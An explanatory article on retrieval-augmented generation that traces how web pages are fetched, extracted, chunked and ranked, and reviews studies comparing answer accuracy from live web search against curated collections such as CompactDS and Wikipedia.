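# Why language models answer worse from raw web pages than from curated text

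## From a web page to an answer: the steps and the terms

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to a language model's input. The model then writes its answer from those documents and from what it learned in training. This lets a system answer questions about recent events, prices or opening hours, which training alone does not reliably cover, and gives the user sources to check. Most assistants that search the web before answering use some form of RAG.

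A web page contains code for a browser alongside text for a person, and much of that text is menus, notices and links. The same language model often answers worse from pages that a program fetched when the question was asked than from text that someone cleaned and selected beforehand. Both the state of the pages and the choice of sources contribute to this gap, and separating their effects requires knowing what happens between the question and the answer.

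### One question, six steps

Suppose someone asks an assistant when the last entry to Marlow Road Pool is on a Saturday. The pool and its page are invented, but the page is built like many real ones:

```html
<nav><ul>
  <li><a href="/">Home</a></li>
  <li><a href="/parks">Parks</a></li>
  <li><a href="/pools">Pools</a></li>
  <li><a href="/jobs">Jobs</a></li>
</ul></nav>
<div class="cookie-banner" id="cc-main">
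  <p>We use cookies to improve your visit.</p>
  <button onclick="acceptAll()">Accept all</button>
  <button onclick="openSettings()">Settings</button>
</div>
<h1>Marlow Road Pool</h1>
<p>The pool reopened in May after repairs to the roof. Last entry is 45 minutes before closing.</p>
<table>
  <tr><th>Day</th><th>Opens</th><th>Closes</th></tr>
  <tr><td>Monday to Friday</td><td>06:30</td><td>21:00</td></tr>
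  <tr><td>Saturday</td><td>08:00</td><td>18:00</td></tr>
  <tr><td>Sunday</td><td>09:00</td><td>16:00</td></tr>
</table>
```

The answer is 17:15. Getting it takes one sentence of the paragraph and one cell of the table.

The system first passes the question to a search engine and gets back a ranked list of addresses, each with a line or two of preview text. *Semantics Delivery Network* (Hua and Xiao, 2026) describes a setup common in production, in which services such as Brave and Exa supply this list but not the pages. A second program therefore has to fetch each page by downloading its HTML, the markup language of the web. The result is a raw page, in which the content is mixed with markup, scripts, menus and advertisements.

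The next step is extraction, in which an extractor turns the HTML into plain text or Markdown, a light notation that marks headings and tables with punctuation. It also removes whatever its rules classify as boilerplate, which is any text on the page other than its content. The boilerplate on the pool page is the menu and the cookie notice, and other pages also have footers, advertisements and links to related articles. A good extractor would keep the pool page's heading, paragraph and table, with each closing time still in the row for its day. Companies such as Firecrawl and Jina sell fetching and extraction as one service, and the industry calls these services readers. In RAG research, however, the reader is the language model that receives the text and writes the answer.

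Pages are often too long to pass to the model whole, so the system cuts the extracted text into chunks, which it indexes and retrieves as single units. A chunk is commonly a few hundred to a thousand tokens long. Tokens are the word pieces a language model takes as input. The pool page would fit in one chunk, but a page listing every pool in the city might not, and a cut could then separate the last-entry rule from the hours it applies to.

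The system now ranks the chunks by relevance to the question. The quick method uses embeddings. An embedding is a vector, a long list of numbers, that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. One model (the encoder) computes a vector for every chunk and for the question, and the system picks the chunks whose vectors are nearest the question's. Many systems combine this with plain word matching. A reranker, a slower model that processes the question and one chunk together, can then reorder the top few dozen chunks.

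Finally, the reader receives the question and the top chunks, which make up its context, and writes the answer. In *Tessera*, Hua, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a system of this kind that covers the whole English Wikipedia. They stored chunks of 1,024 tokens, had a reranker score 50 candidates for each question, and gave the top three, about 3,000 tokens, to the reader, a small open model. Because they already held the collection, they could do the fetching, extracting and chunking before any question arrived. A system that answers from the live web has to do much of that work while the user waits.

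A fault at any step can make the pool answer wrong, and you can sometimes tell from the wrong answer which step failed. If the reader receives only the table, it will probably answer 18:00, the closing time. If the extractor runs the cells together and the reader takes the weekday figure, it will answer 20:15. A table that has lost its heading could describe any pool. If the search engine never returned the page, no later step can recover it.

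### What a raw page holds

The fragment above is roughly 275 tokens long. About 20 of them are relevant to the question: the pool's name, the sentence about last entry, the word "Saturday", the column label "Closes" and the time. The menu and cookie notice take up about 125. Most of the rest is the table's tags, which are also overhead but, unlike the menu and cookie notice, help answer the question by showing that 18:00 is Saturday's closing time. The heading, paragraph and table would take about 80 tokens in Markdown, which would still show this.

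Token counts like these are approximate. The usual rule of thumb is that a token is four characters, or three quarters of a word. This would put the fragment's 740 or so characters at 185 tokens, but the real figure is much higher because tags and brackets break up into many short tokens. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, compared the tokenizers of ten model families on eight kinds of text. The number of characters per token differed between tokenizers by roughly 20 to 50 per cent on most kinds of text, and by more on numbers and emojis. Any page size converted by the rule of thumb is therefore uncertain by at least that much.

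Real pages are far larger than the fragment, though how much larger depends on what one counts. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *An Index-based Approach for Efficient and Effective Web Content Extraction* that the median HTML source, including scripts and styles, was 869.8 KB in August 2025. They convert this to about 223,000 tokens, of which about 9,000 remain without the scripts and styles. They cite the HTTP Archive, which loads millions of web pages and records what each one downloads. The Archive's data do not support either number as the size of a page's HTML.

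Chen and colleagues' figure of 869.8 KB is almost certainly the combined size of a page's HTML, style sheets and JavaScript, not the size of the HTML alone. The *Page Weight* chapter of the Web Almanac, a yearly analysis of the Archive's data, gives the median desktop home page of 2025 as 22 KB of HTML, 82 KB of style sheets and 697 KB of JavaScript, about 800 KB in total. The style sheets and scripts in these totals are separate files, and a program that requests only a page's HTML never downloads them. Google's crawler does download such files to render a page, but *Inside Googlebot* (Google, 2026) explains that each file's bytes are counted separately from the HTML's.

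The bytes are also compressed. HTTP Archive's *State of the Web* (2026) report counts a page's total kilobytes as sent over the network, and most servers compress text before sending it, so dividing those bytes by four does not give the number of tokens. According to the *Page Weight* chapter, Amazon's British site sends 423 KB of JavaScript, which unpacks to 1,721 KB. So 223,000 tokens is much too high for the HTML of a typical page and probably much too low for the HTML with all its scripts and styles.

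Dave Smart, the analyst for the *Page Weight* chapter, gives the more useful number in Tame the Bots' *2 MB is a lot of HTML*, which measures the main HTML file alone, both compressed and decompressed. For inner pages (those other than a site's home page), the desktop median is 21 KB compressed and 91 KB decompressed. By the four-character rule, 91 KB is about 23,000 tokens, a tenth of Chen and colleagues' larger figure and more than twice their smaller one of 9,000. Those 9,000 tokens correspond to about 35 KB, close to a widely quoted median of 33 KB, but Smart points out that this median covers every HTML file a page loads and measures them compressed. One inner page in ten has a main file of at least about 390 KB, or roughly 100,000 tokens.

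The web pages in the preliminary experiments of *HtmlRAG* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2024) averaged over 80,000 tokens, and more than 90 per cent of those were styles, scripts, comments and other material of no use to a reader. Cleaning left a little over 4,000 tokens per page. The 80,000 average is larger than Smart's 91 KB, but the two figures need not conflict, because a few enormous files can pull an average far above the median.

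Even without its separate script files, a raw page is mostly not prose. Zeunert (2025), writing in the *Web Performance Calendar*, examined the largest HTML files he could find. He found images and fonts encoded as text, a menu with over 7,000 items, and large blocks of "hydration state", a copy of the page's data that its scripts need when they take control of the page in the browser. One list of hotels had references to 3,561 images in such a block. These are extreme cases, but many modern sites put the same facts into the file twice, once as visible text and once as data for the scripts.

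Visible text is a small part of a web page. According to the Web Almanac's *SEO* (2025) chapter, the median inner page shows a desktop visitor 339 words, or about 450 tokens, against some 23,000 for the median file. The ratio is only indicative, since the two medians describe different quantities. Not all 339 words are content. The median desktop page has 43 links to other pages of its own site, and at two or three words a link that would be 86 to 129 words, or roughly 25 to 38 per cent of the 339. In Hua and Xiao's test, the chunks that reached the model for the median query came to 7.1 KB, out of 761 KB of HTML from five pages.

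### Two meanings of "curated"

Curated input is text that someone prepared before anyone asked the question. They may have cleaned the text and kept the structure of its tables, headings and lists. They may also have selected sources that are reliable and relevant to the question. A text can be good in form but poor in selection, or the reverse.

Hua and colleagues give an example in which the only failure was in extracting the page's text. The question was who produced *Willy Wonka & the Chocolate Factory*. The system found the film's Wikipedia article and ranked the right chunk first, so a better search engine would not have helped. The article lists the two producers in a single cell of its infobox, the summary panel at the side of the page, and the extractor lost the contents of that cell. The reader received the label "Produced by" with nothing after it and answered "Mel Stuart", who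 directed the film.

The pool question can also fail when extraction works. If the top search result is a visitors' guide with last year's opening hours, the reader will give last year's hours, even from faultless Markdown.

Researchers usually compare web input with one of these curated baselines:

- Gold passages: the reader receives only a passage that is known to contain the answer, which is the limiting case of curation and something no working system can guarantee.
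- Wikipedia passage collections: articles from a single edited site, which researchers cut into passages in advance, usually after stripping out tables, infoboxes and lists.
- Filtered web collections: pages from a web crawl that have survived heavy filtering, such as the bulk of CompactDS, the collection that *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025) describes.

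Most disputes about raw web input confuse the form of the text with the selection of pages, often because of the baseline chosen. A study that compares a Wikipedia passage collection with live search results changes both at once, because the passages are cleaner and all come from one edited encyclopedia. If accuracy drops on the live results, a builder can't tell from that alone whether to replace the extractor or the search engine. Tan and colleagues studied only form, and found that models answer better from HTML than from plain text. Their cleaning step had already cut the HTML to 6 per cent of its original length, and a further step pruned it to the parts relevant to the question. The finding therefore supports keeping a page's structure, but not giving a model the page as fetched, and it has no bearing on whether the page was the right one to fetch.

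## Measuring the loss: curated sources against live web search

The size of the loss depends on the reader model, the questions and the curated text that researchers choose for comparison. In one of the more careful tests of a curated collection against live search, a small model scored 3.8 points lower with search, while a larger one did about equally well with both. Some tests show no loss, and in a few the live web gives better answers.

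In these end-to-end comparisons, researchers change the source of the text, keep the questions and the reader model the same, and count the correct answers. The useful comparisons include a no-retrieval baseline, in which the model answers from training alone. Some systems gain from web text, but less than they would from a curated collection. Others do worse with web text than with no retrieved text. Both kinds do worse than a system that uses the collection, but only the second kind would improve with search switched off.

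### A filtered collection against Google Search

The CompactDS collection holds about 380 billion words. Lyu, Duan and colleagues built it for *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, filtering its main web-crawl part from 894 billion words to 172 billion. The rest of the collection includes books, research papers, mathematics pages, code, forums and Wikipedia.

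They then replaced the CompactDS collection with Google Search and kept the same reader, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The search system sent each question to Google, downloaded up to ten results, extracted the text of web pages and PDFs, and cut it into chunks of up to 512 words. The reader received the three chunks that an embedding model ranked highest, whereas it had received ten passages of 256 words from CompactDS. All five benchmarks use exam-style questions. MMLU and the harder MMLU Pro test academic knowledge, AGI Eval draws on exams such as the SAT, MATH draws on mathematics competitions, and GPQA tests graduate-level science with questions whose answers are hard to look up.

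| Benchmark | No retrieval | Google Search | CompactDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.9 | 70.5 | 75.3 |
| MMLU Pro | 39.8 | 42.8 | 53.1 |
| AGI Eval | 56.2 | 59.7 | 58.9 |
| MATH | 46.9 | 51.4 | 55.9 |
| GPQA | 29.9 | 31.9 | 32.4 |
| Average | 48.3 | 51.3 | 55.1 |

Search helped on every benchmark, but on average the curated collection helped about twice as much. The gap between them averages 3.8 points and varies widely by benchmark. MMLU Pro, where search trails by 10.3 points, accounts for more than half of that average. On GPQA the two are half a point apart, and on AGI Eval search is slightly ahead.

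The reader got ten passages from the collection and only three from search, but this difference mattered little. With three passages from CompactDS the average was still 54.1, and with ten chunks from Google it stayed at 51.3. In the three-passage runs, the reader had half as many words from the collection as from the web.

The removal of leaked answers matters more. These benchmarks are so well known that their questions appear all over the web, often with solutions, so a search engine can return the answers. Lyu and colleagues deleted every paragraph of a search result that shared any thirteen consecutive words with the question. For CompactDS they used a milder rule, deleting a paragraph only if more than 70 per cent of its thirteen-word sequences overlapped with a question's. The strict rule can also delete a legitimate textbook passage that quotes the same definition as the question.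 It lowered the search system's score by 2.6 points on MMLU, 3.6 on MMLU Pro and 1.4 on GPQA, and nobody knows how much of that drop came from removing leaked answers. Restoring all the lost points would put search ahead on GPQA and halve the gap on MMLU, but would leave a gap of 6.7 points on MMLU Pro.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the sources themselves. The search system could use at most ten documents per question, and fewer when a site returned an error or a Captcha, whereas CompactDS offered 1.9 billion passages. An "oracle" test supports this explanation. The researchers used the known correct answers to pick, from 100 candidates, the three passages that most raised the reader's probability of answering correctly. With this selection, search scored 48.2 on MMLU Pro and CompactDS scored 63.1. Even with ordinary ranking, CompactDS scored 53.1, higher than search did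 with the oracle. Better reranking could not have closed the gap, because the ten pages did not contain enough useful material.

Curation alone does not explain the collection's lead either. With only Wikipedia, the reader averaged 49.0 or 49.4 on these exams, depending on the copy, which is below its average with live Google search. CompactDS did better because it was both curated and very broad.

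The gap disappeared with a stronger reader in the researchers' tests. QwQ 32B, an open model that reasons at length before answering, scored 63.1 on the hardest part of GPQA with either source and 58.1 with neither. On 500 MATH problems it scored 94.0 with search and 93.2 with the collection, a difference of four problems. These results don't establish that better readers can do without curated text, because the comparison leaves out MMLU Pro, where the small reader lost most, and the small reader had already shown almost no gap on GPQA.

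In both systems the reader received extracted, chunked and ranked text. The 3.8 points therefore mostly measure selection, and are weak evidence of what happens when a model has to read a page as fetched.

### Right answers, wrong answers and refusals

If accuracy is the only measure, a model that doesn't know the answer gets the same zero whether it declines to answer or invents something. CRAG, a 2024 benchmark, counts the two separately and is still the clearest demonstration of why that matters, though the models in it are long out of date.

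*CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,409 questions on finance, sports, music, film and general subjects, with up to 50 stored pages per question from the Brave search engine. In the simplest task, the model receives material from five pages drawn at random from the top ten results. The prompt includes an instruction to reply "I don't know" when unsure.

The truthfulness score is the average over all questions, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Human graders can also give half a point for a useful answer with minor errors. With automatic grading, the score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

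Out of every 1,000 questions, GPT-4 Turbo without retrieval answered 335 correctly, got 135 wrong and declined 530, for a score of 33.5 − 13.5 = 20.0. With the web material it answered 359 correctly, got 282 wrong and declined 359, for a score of 35.9 − 28.2 = 7.7. It declined 171 fewer questions with the web material, for a net increase of 24 right answers and 147 wrong ones.

The web text raised accuracy by 2.4 points but lowered truthfulness by 12.3, because wrong answers rose by 14.7 points. Whether that is a loss overall depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The web text was a net benefit only if a wrong answer does less than about a sixth as much harm as a right answer does good, which may be true for a film quiz but not for a pharmacy.

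All eight models that Yang and colleagues tested, including GPT-4 Turbo, gave both more right answers and more wrong answers with web text. Truthfulness fell for seven of them and rose for Llama 3 70B, from 3.4 to 4.5.

These models read only short previews or excerpts of web pages, although CRAG stores the complete HTML. The researchers filled GPT-4 Turbo's 4,000-token window for web text with "webpage snippets" in their original order. In CRAG's data, a snippet is a short preview from the search engine. Five such previews would come nowhere near filling 4,000 tokens, which suggests that the researchers used text cut from the pages instead, but the paper does not make this clear. Either way, the model saw a small fraction of the five pages, since five typical HTML files would contain over 100,000 tokens.

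The web text also often lacked the answer. The researchers estimate that the top five results contain the needed fact for about 69 per cent of questions, so for the rest the best available reply was "I don't know". CRAG's result therefore describes a model that was given short, often insufficient web text and answered anyway.

The same benchmark allows a partial comparison with a curated source. In another task, the model could use databases of facts about subjects such as companies, films and athletes, as well as web text. GPT-4 Turbo then got 41.3 per cent right and 25.1 per cent wrong, a score of 16.2. This was higher than its score with web text alone but lower than its score without retrieval. The comparison favours the databases, because the researchers generated 1,984 of the 4,409 questions from them.

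Better processing of the same web pages helped considerably. *Revisiting the Solution of Meta KDD Cup 2024* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for a contest based on CRAG. The system extracted the text of the five pages, split it into small chunks, reranked them and passed only the best five chunks to the model. It also forced an "I don't know" on certain fast-changing questions and on questions that needed arithmetic. Llama 3 70B scored 11.8 with this system, against about −7 for both baselines, the model alone and the organisers' simple RAG system. It got 30.0 per cent of answers right, within the baselines' range of 28.0 to 34.8, but only 18.2 per cent wrong, against 35.3 and 41.6. It is unclear how much of that reduction came from cleaner text and how much from the forced refusals.

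### Where the live web matches curated text or beats it

*Search-E1* (Liang, Ma and Chen, 2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to send its own search queries, once with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and once with Google Search. It tested each version on the source it had trained with, using multi-hop questions, which require facts from more than one document. Exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference ignoring case, punctuation and articles, was 0.389 with Google and 0.382 with Wikipedia.

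The two versions are tied, because the gap between them is about as large as the variation between training runs that differed only in their random seed (a standard deviation of 0.006 in the model's average over a wider set of seven benchmarks). The source also changed in both training and testing, so the comparison can't show whether Google returned better text or the model learned better habits by training with it. The tie is still informative because these question sets were built from Wikipedia, which should have favoured the Wikipedia version.

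The model's input explains much of the result. Each Google search returned only titles, addresses and snippets, so the model never saw a web page. To make a snippet, Google fetches the page, discards the markup and menus, and picks out the lines closest to the query. Snippets are therefore close to curated text in form, and the test shows that the open web can serve as well as Wikipedia when the text has already been cleaned.

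*Search From the Start* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It compares three sources for a model that writes its own queries: Wikipedia, a large stored web collection called Sphere, and live search through Tavily, a search service for language models. Accuracy was highest with Tavily. But the two stored collections were searched with BM25, which ranks text by matching words, so Tavily's advantage may come partly from its different search method.

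Neither test used a strong model with a properly vetted collection. The best evidence for that combination comes from Iceland, where a public information service on the European Union was preparing for the 2026 referendum on accession talks. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini models answer 287 questions twice, once using about 670 expert-written articles from the service's archive and once searching the open web. Five social science students with a background in EU affairs judged the answers.

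Reviewers found that 91.5 per cent of the web version's answers addressed the question, against 48.5 per cent for the archive, whose articles date from 2011 to 2013. When the archive had nothing suitable, the model usually reported that. Among the answers that did address the question, factual accuracy was 89 per cent for the archive and 85 per cent for the web, a difference that could be due to chance.

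Reviewers flagged at least one cited source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35 per cent of the web answers, and 87 of the 110 flags were for untrustworthiness. They considered 87 per cent of the archive's on-topic answers publishable after minor edits, compared with 72 per cent of the web's. Measuring only accuracy would therefore miss a difference that matters to an institution publishing the answers under its own name.

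Two features of the study limit this result. The reviewers could see which version they were judging, because they had to see its sources to judge them. The comparison of on-topic answers also covers different questions for each version, because the archive version answered only the questions it had material for.

### Current models with search on and off

Most 2026 tests of commercial models compare answers with web search on and off, so they include a no-retrieval baseline but no comparison with curated sources. They measure what web search adds, which depends heavily on the question.

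Chatbots answer questions about recent events much more accurately with web search. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), they answered 89 to 97 per cent of multiple-choice news questions correctly with search and 51 to 61 per cent without it. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) reports that scores fell by 17 to 74.5 points when search was off.

Curated sources also help models look up published rules, especially when the model is small. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026), GPT-5.4 Mini's score on questions about entries in the code's main table rose from 32.2 to 81.9 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained only 5.6 points on the same questions, at 538 times the cost.

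On expert knowledge the gain is modest. Five frontier models gained between 1.5 and 5.2 points in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026).

Search can lower accuracy when the answer isn't on the web. It lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy by 11.8 points on the riddles from many cultures in *CulturalRiddles* (2026), possibly because a search engine matches a riddle's words and not its trick. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) also reports lower accuracy with search on two multiple-choice tests, one of social bias and one of safety knowledge, neither of which requires looking anything up.

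Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested thirteen models with and without search on questions whose answers change over time. Search helped all thirteen, by between 2.1 and 30.6 points, but the effect also depended on the search tool. GPT-5.4 scored 48.6 per cent without search and 70.1 with OpenAI's built-in search. With Tavily it scored 41.0, and with the search engine DuckDuckGo 36.1, both lower than without search.

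The percentages fit a set of 144 questions, so the drop from 48.6 to 41.0 is eleven questions and might be partly luck. The 29-point gap between the built-in tool and Tavily is too large to be luck. So a frontier model can still do worse with live web input, and the choice of search service can matter more than whether the model gets web input at all. The built-in tool may have done so much better because it returns better pages or cleaner text, or GPT-5.4 may have had more training with it. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, did about as well with Tavily as with a stand-in for OpenAI's search, which suggests that the tool's quality doesn't fully explain the gap.

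All such tests compare products. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026), a study of five commercial models, explains that each vendor's search tool differs and that the model decides whether to use it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports lower hallucination rates with browsing. On three sets of factual prompts, gpt-5-thinking's rates were 1.1, 1.4 and 3.7 per cent with browsing disabled, and 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0 per cent with it enabled. The measure differs from CRAG's, but these results suggest that the increase in wrong answers CRAG found for GPT-4 Turbo is not inevitable.

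### From a gap to its cause

An end-to-end gap is good evidence for choosing a source. If a curated collection beats live search by ten points on your own questions with your own reader model, the collection is the better choice wherever it covers the question. The gap is much weaker evidence about why live search did worse, because the two setups can differ in several ways at once. CompactDS and Google differed in breadth, chunk size, ranking and leak filter. In the Iceland comparison, the archive and the web differed in age, prompt and search method, with an embedding index used for the archive while the model itself searched the web.

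A gap of zero is just as easy to misread, because the source may make no difference or two differences may cancel out. The Icelandic web answers gained from better coverage but lost from poorer sources, so a single score combining the two effects could have shown no gap.

Extra control conditions can rule out some explanations for a difference in scores. *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026), which tests question answering over speech transcripts, includes a condition where the model receives text from the wrong subject area, processed in the same way as the right text. A model may score higher merely because retrieved text changes the format of its answers, so any gain over this control must come from the content. The main finding is that refining the transcripts made them better as text but no more useful for answering questions. Speech transcripts are not web pages,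 but the result is a reason not to assume that cleaner input explains a better score.

Controls of this kind don't show which step failed. If the pool assistant answers 17:15 from a curated copy of the page and 18:00 from the live one, the score records one lost answer whether the extractor, the chunking, the ranker or the reader lost the rule about last entry.

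## Locating the step at which the answer is lost

To find the step that failed, you mark the words in the source page that support the correct answer and look for them in each step's output. The answer was lost at the first step whose output no longer contains them.

For this to work, the system has to save every intermediate result: the HTML as received, the extracted text, the chunks, the ranked candidates and the exact text given to the reader. On the live web the saved HTML matters most, because the page may have changed by the time anyone looks into a wrong answer.

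Suppose the pool assistant answers 18:00, and its source was a long page listing every pool in the city. Three pieces of that page support the correct answer of 17:15: the sentence about last entry, the Saturday row of the Marlow Road table, and the column label "Closes". The search for them might go like this:

1. HTML: all three pieces are there, so the fetch worked.
2. Extracted text: all three are there, and the row still sits under its column labels.
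3. Chunks: every piece is in some chunk, but the cut falls between the sentence and the table.
4. Ranked candidates: both chunks are on the list. The reranker puts the table's chunk first and the sentence's chunk seventh.
5. Reader's input: the system passes on the top three chunks, and the sentence about last entry is missing.

The sentence containing the answer disappears when the system shortens the ranked list to three chunks. The cause may still be the earlier chunking step, because a chunk boundary a few lines further down would have kept all three pieces of text together. A trace can show where the sentence was lost, but finding out why may require a second experiment.

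### A trace across Wikipedia

Hua and colleagues ran this procedure on 7,378 questions with their Wikipedia system. The questions come from three public sets: Natural Questions, which people typed into Google; NQ-Tables, whose answers are in tables; and SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts. For each question, the language model GPT-5.6 Luna read the Wikipedia article that the question set cites and quoted the fragments that support the reference answer. The researchers then searched for every fragment in the extracted text, the stored chunks, the 100 best search candidates, the 50 the reranker scored, and the three the reader received.

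The researchers left 1,495 questions, a fifth of the total, out of the trace because the article did not support the reference answer with valid quotes. Articles change and reference answers go out of date. The system scored 70.7 per cent on the full evaluation set of 7,851 questions and 79.3 per cent on the 6,245 whose article supports the reference. It must therefore have scored about 37 per cent on the other 1,606, which account for some 1,000 of its 2,300 wrong answers. Anyone debugging a system should set such questions aside first, since a better extractor or ranker would do little for most of them.

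The remaining 5,883 questions divide as follows, in per cent:

| Question set | Questions | Evidence reached the reader | Stored, not delivered | Not verbatim in any chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,538 | 50.7 | 24.7 | 21.6 |
| NQ-Tables | 498 | 41.8 | 18.9 | 31.3 |
| SimpleQA | 2,847 | 70.5 | 8.8 | 17.2 |
| All | 5,883 | 59.5 | 16.5 | 20.3 |

The rows add up to a few points less than 100 because they leave out cases where the quoted words occur in a chunk but the grading model did not mark that chunk as supporting the answer.

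The 16.5 per cent of questions for which the system stored the evidence but did not deliver it come to 972. For 362 of them, the evidence was not among the first 100 candidates. For another 110, it was among the 100 but not among the 50 that went to the reranker. For the other 500, more than half, it reached the reranker but was not ranked in the top three. The system had usually found the right article by then but delivered the wrong part of it, since at least one of the ten best-ranked chunks came from the right article for 92.7 per cent of the supported questions.

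### Words that change form and words that vanish

Most of the 20.3 per cent in the last column is an artefact of exact search. Extractors alter spacing, drop punctuation and reorder words, so an exact search can miss a sentence that is still there in slightly different form. When Hua and colleagues ignored case, punctuation, whitespace and word order, the share of questions with at least one fragment missing from every stored chunk fell to 7.6 per cent, or 449 questions. The share whose evidence reached the reader rose from 59.5 to 72.1 per cent. Exact matching had therefore overstated the number of questions affected by extraction and chunking nearly threefold.

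The true losses are concentrated in tables and captions. Extraction lost 1 per cent of the quoted paragraph fragments, 16 per cent of the table cells, 40 per cent of the figure captions and 44 per cent of the table captions. For 81 per cent of the 449 questions, the missing fragment was a table cell, a table header or a caption. A typical example is the loss of the producers' names from the infobox of *Willy Wonka & the Chocolate Factory*.

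A table cell can also reach the reader without the labels that give it meaning. Of the quoted cells that the researchers found word for word in a chunk, 31 per cent were in a chunk without the table's leading column headers. When a long table is split over several chunks, only the first has the header row. Later chunks of an article also lack its title. If the pool's Saturday row arrives as "08:00, 18:00" with no labels, a search for "18:00" succeeds at every step, but the reader still has to guess which figure is the closing time. A trace should therefore look for the labels as well as the value.

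Repairing one step may do little for accuracy if the next step loses the same words. The researchers re-extracted all of Wikipedia with the extractor set to keep more text, then rebuilt the index. This doubled coverage of the 449 questions, yet accuracy rose by no more than 0.8 points on any question set. The index now contained the recovered table cells, but their chunks still had to rank in the top three.

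### What the missing passage is worth

Hua and colleagues tested whether the reader would have used the missing evidence by running an oracle test, which supplies information a working system could not have. They took the 715 questions for which one stored chunk contained every quoted fragment but exact matching did not find the evidence in the reader's input. They kept the reader's first two chunks and replaced the third with the chunk that held the evidence, which made the input 71 tokens longer on average. Accuracy rose from 49.1 to 78.5 per cent, with 226 answers changing from wrong to right and 16 from right to wrong.

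Most of the improvement came from the passage that held the evidence rather than from simply having more text from the right article. The researchers tested this on the 667 questions for which the article had another chunk of similar length. The reader answered 339 of these correctly with its original three chunks. Adding the other chunk from the same article raised this to 353, a gain of 2.1 points, while adding the chunk that held the evidence instead raised it to 522, a gain of 27.4 points.

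The effect was largest on SimpleQA, where accuracy rose from 41.7 to 89.7 per cent. On Natural Questions it rose from 51.9 to 75.3 per cent. Small models seldom learn SimpleQA's obscure facts in training, so their answers depend more on the passage.

On 93 of the 715 questions, exact matching missed evidence that had already reached the reader in a different format, which makes the result slightly less clear. With the oracle chunk, the reader answered only 8 more of these questions correctly. On the other 622, it answered 202 more correctly, a gain of 32 percentage points. Even with the right passage in its input, the reader still failed on about a fifth of the 715 questions.

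The 29-point gain also applies only to the questions that the researchers chose because the evidence was missing. Across all 5,883 supported questions, the 210 additional right answers raise accuracy by 3.6 points. That is still a substantial gain from changing one chunk in three, but a builder can't expect a better ranker to add 29 points overall.

Outside Wikipedia, too, retrieval often finds the right document but misses the relevant part. In *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering*, Kobeissi and Langlais (2026) used 150 questions about company filings to the US securities regulator. Their basic embedding search had a chunk from the right filing among its first five results for 88 per cent of the questions, but on average those results covered only 34 per cent of the printed pages that contained the evidence. Even when they limited the search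 to the right filing, coverage rose only to 60 per cent.

On the 50 questions that ask for a calculated figure, the reader, a small open model, gave a matching number for 26 per cent when the search covered only the right filing and 34 per cent when it covered only the right pages. That is a difference of only four answers. Most of the remaining errors probably came from choosing the wrong chunks of the right pages or from the reader's arithmetic.

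An oracle test sets an upper bound only for the parts of a system that it leaves unchanged. Kobeissi and Langlais describe their oracle results as upper bounds, but a model they trained to rank the pages of financial filings exceeded one of them. The standard search found 68 per cent of the needed pages when it was limited to the right filing. On the same 50 questions, the trained model found 81 per cent while searching every filing. The 68 per cent was a limit only for the standard ranking method with a perfect choice of document.

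### From the groups to the overall score

The trace and the answers can be combined to show how much each kind of loss contributes to the final score. Hua and colleagues sorted the 5,883 questions into four groups, this time with tolerant matching. The numbers of right and wrong answers below follow from their percentages:

| What happened to the evidence | Questions | Accuracy (%) | Right | Wrong |
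|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article absent from the ten best-ranked chunks | 421 | 39.9 | 168 | 253 |
| Lost in extraction or chunking | 390 | 60.8 | 237 | 153 |
| Stored, not delivered | 832 | 54.0 | 449 | 383 |
| Delivered to the reader | 4,240 | 90.7 | 3,846 | 394 |
| All | 5,883 | 79.9 | 4,700 | 1,183 |

The overall score is the average of the four accuracies, weighted by the number of questions in each group:

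(421 × 39.9 + 390 × 60.8 + 832 × 54.0 + 4,240 × 90.7) ÷ 5,883 = 79.9

The extraction and chunking group has 390 questions, compared with 449 in the earlier count. The other 59 probably also had an article outside the top ten, which would put them in the first row.

If the system answered every group of questions as well as the group whose evidence reached the model, its score would rise 10.8 points to 90.7. Of those points, 5.2 would come from delivering the stored passages it left out, 3.6 from ranking the right articles highly enough, and 2.0 from better extraction and chunking. For this system, better passage selection could therefore raise the score more than twice as much as a better extractor.

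These estimates are generous, because the questions whose evidence goes missing may also be harder to answer. The oracle test supports this, since the reader scored 78.5 per cent rather than 90.7 when given the right chunk. If 78.5 per cent is the realistic target for the 832 questions whose evidence was not delivered, their share of the possible gain falls from 5.2 points to 3.5.

The table also shows that the reader can often answer correctly when evidence is lost. Evidence was lost for 1,643 questions, and the reader still got 854 of them (52 per cent) right. It may have learned the answer in training or found it in a chunk from another article. In other cases the remaining fragments may have been enough, since the researchers counted evidence as lost when a single fragment was missing. The reader would get far fewer questions about a council's swimming pool right this way, because it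 would not have learned last Saturday's timetable in training and few other pages carry it.

A third of the wrong answers came when the evidence was in the reader's input, but some of these may not be reading errors. The researchers examined 150 wrong answers from Tessera, an improved version of their system, taking 50 from each question set. An outdated reference answer or a grading mistake explained 36 of the 50 from Natural Questions, 25 from NQ-Tables and 6 from SimpleQA. Of the remaining 83, the reader had misused evidence it received in 63 cases and had not received the evidence in 20. Tessera delivers more of the evidence to the reader, so the reader's share of these errors is larger than it would be in an ordinary system.

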